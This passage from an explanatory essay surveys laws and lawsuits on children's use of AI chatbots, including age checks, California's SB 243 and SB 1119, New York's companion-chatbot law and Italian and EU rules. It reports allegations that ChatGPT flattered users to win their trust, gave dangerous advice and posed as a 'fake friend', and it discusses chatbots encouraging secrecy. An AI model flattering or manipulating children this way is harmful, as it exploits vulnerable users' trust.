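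Those adults then have to prove their age, perhaps with a photograph of their face or an identity card, which reduces their privacy. Anyone who wants to ask a chatbot about an illness or a violent husband may hesitate to show a passport first. Companies can also lose the documents they collect. One better method is for a bank or a public office that already has someone's date of birth to issue a digital credential, which the person's phone can use to prove that she is over eighteen without revealing her name or birthday. This solves much of the problem for adults who have such a credential and a suitable phone, but not for those who don't.

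Age-based protections serve the youngest children least well. ChatGPT's teen version starts at thirteen, but many younger children already use chatbots. A ten-year-old who claims to be fourteen gets protections designed for someone older, and one who uses her mother's account may get none. Google, by contrast, has let parents give children under thirteen access to its Gemini chatbot through a supervised account since 2025. This involves a parent who knows the child's real age, but it also gives young children access to a chatbot when no trial has tested how chatbots affect friendship at that age.

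### Lawmakers

Legislators have acted quickly since the deaths of Sewell Setzer and other teenagers who had confided in chatbots. The main rules differ in who they hold responsible.

| Rule | Main duties towards children | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Law 132 of 2025 | A parent must consent before a child under 14 uses AI | 10 October 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; take reasonable steps against sexual content | 1 January 2026 |
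| New York's law of October 2026 | No "unsafe" companion features for anyone under 18; age checks | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Determine ages or protect every user as a child; assess risks before release; submit to independent audits | Mostly 1 July 2027 |

Italian law, which applies to most readers of *Popotus*, lets children consent to the use of their data from the age of fourteen, provided the company explains that use in terms they can easily understand. Leaving the decision for younger children to parents suits subsidiarity, but it also leaves parents with much of the burden, and the law does not specify how a company must check that the person who clicked "I agree" is a parent. No fine under this rule seems to have become public. Under older law, Italy's data protection authority had already ordered Replika in 2023 to stop using Italians' data, partly because the app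 had no effective age check, and in 2025 it fined the maker, Luka, five million euros.

European Union law adds two general protections. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause them significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required companies to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. A six-year-old talking to a soft toy may not recognize an AI that would be obvious to an adult.

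California began with SB 243, which requires companies to tell minors that a chatbot is artificial and lets families sue companies that break the law, according to a California Senate summary. Its protections for minors had a large gap because they applied only when a company knew that a user was a minor, so a company that never asked had fewer obligations. The law's reminder to take a break is also modest, since a child who chats for two and a half hours every evening may never see one.

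On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, presumably after Adam Raine. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that companies must now determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Asking users to tick a box confirming their age will not be enough. For apps, the phone's operating system will send the company the user's age bracket, such as "under 13". On the web, companies will probably have to estimate ages from faces or use identity documents or cryptographic proofs. The law covers any chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so it will probably apply to some general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps.

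By default, companies must switch off a chatbot's lasting memory and push notifications for children. These defaults address what makes a chatbot seem like a friend, but a chatbot without memory is also a worse tutor, since it has no record of which fractions a pupil got wrong last week. Eichen and Leong explain that when a company sees a credible, immediate risk that a child will harm herself, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to hers or offer her direct contact with a crisis line. That choice allows for children who would be in more danger if their parents knew. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the wider package Newsom signed also limits the length of chatbot sessions.

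According to *SB 1119*, a California Assembly analysis for legislators, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's duties too prescriptive and burdensome. A group representing startups argued that the bill would cost startups disproportionately. They have a point, since an audit costs a small firm a larger share of its income. But Character.AI was a startup too, and children are no safer with a small company.

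New York went furthest towards putting Leo's letter into law, though its legislators may not have had him in mind. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), a companion chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is a real person with emotions or opinions, or that the two have a real relationship. The law also bans flattery and messages that encourage secrecy. The state's attorney general can sue, and penalties include damages and shutting down the chatbot. Most of the warm replies to Nora would probably break this law.

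Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that parts of the law were vague, and that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. If a ten-year-old shows a chatbot her story about a dragon and it tells her that the middle drags, it may be implying that it has an opinion. If it praises the dragon, a strict regulator could call that flattery. A cautious company might make its chatbot too bland to help anyone. Courts can clarify some of this, but companies will have to decide what to risk before they do.

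New York's legislators tried to limit the harm that age checks do to privacy. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer more than one way of checking age, including one without government identification, and delete the age data afterwards. Colorado also requires companies to estimate users' ages, and its attorney general published draft regulations in August.

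Since the strictest of these duties do not apply until 2027, nobody can yet tell whether they work. Meanwhile, on 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under ordinary consumer protection law, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust and then abused that trust. Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, accused the chatbot of giving dangerous advice while posing as children's "fake friend". OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it has protections many rivals lack. No court has ruled on the allegations. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the lawsuits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety on social media.

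### Lonely children and children's own views

Any of these rules could take something from a child who has little else. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April staff analysis of Adam's Law, connects the spread of companion chatbots with widespread loneliness. New York's law still allows a chatbot to tell a boy that most people would feel hurt in his place. The greater danger is that companies will shut children out altogether. Under Adam's Law, a company that excludes minors has to check ages and explain how it does so, but it avoids almost all the other duties, so exclusion may be the cheapest option.

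A boy who loses his chatbot this way might turn to his classmates, or to a foreign service that checks nothing. The chatbot probably comforted him only briefly, but it did comfort him, and whatever drew him to it may remain. In paragraph 169 of the encyclical, Leo asks for social networks and educational communities that keep young people's uncertainty from turning into loneliness or addiction. By that standard, adults who take a chatbot away from a lonely child should make sure he has human company.

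The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child also gives children rights to information, to privacy, and to express their views on matters that affect them and have those views given weight according to their age and maturity. Fourteen-year-olds ask chatbots about puberty, faith or a violent parent because they don't dare to ask anyone they know. A rule that treats everyone under eighteen alike fits the convention poorly. California's *SB 1119* defines a child as anyone under eighteen, so its protections cover a seventeen-year-old as well as a seven-year-old.

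When the Holy See joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1990, it stated that it interprets the articles on education, religion and privacy in a way that safeguards the "primary and inalienable rights of parents". In the encyclical, Leo uses almost the same words for parents' right to choose their children's education. If a sixteen-year-old wants to keep her conversations private and her father wants to read them, Catholic teaching therefore tends to favour the father, while the convention gives her more grounds to object.

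Leo leaves room for children's views. In the letter he writes that children and adults educate each other, and in November 2025 he spoke of discovering the risks rather than simply being told about them. Before making any rule, parents could ask a child to show them what she does with a chatbot. They may find that she mostly asks it about horses, or that she has been telling it every night that nobody at school likes her, and these call for different rules.
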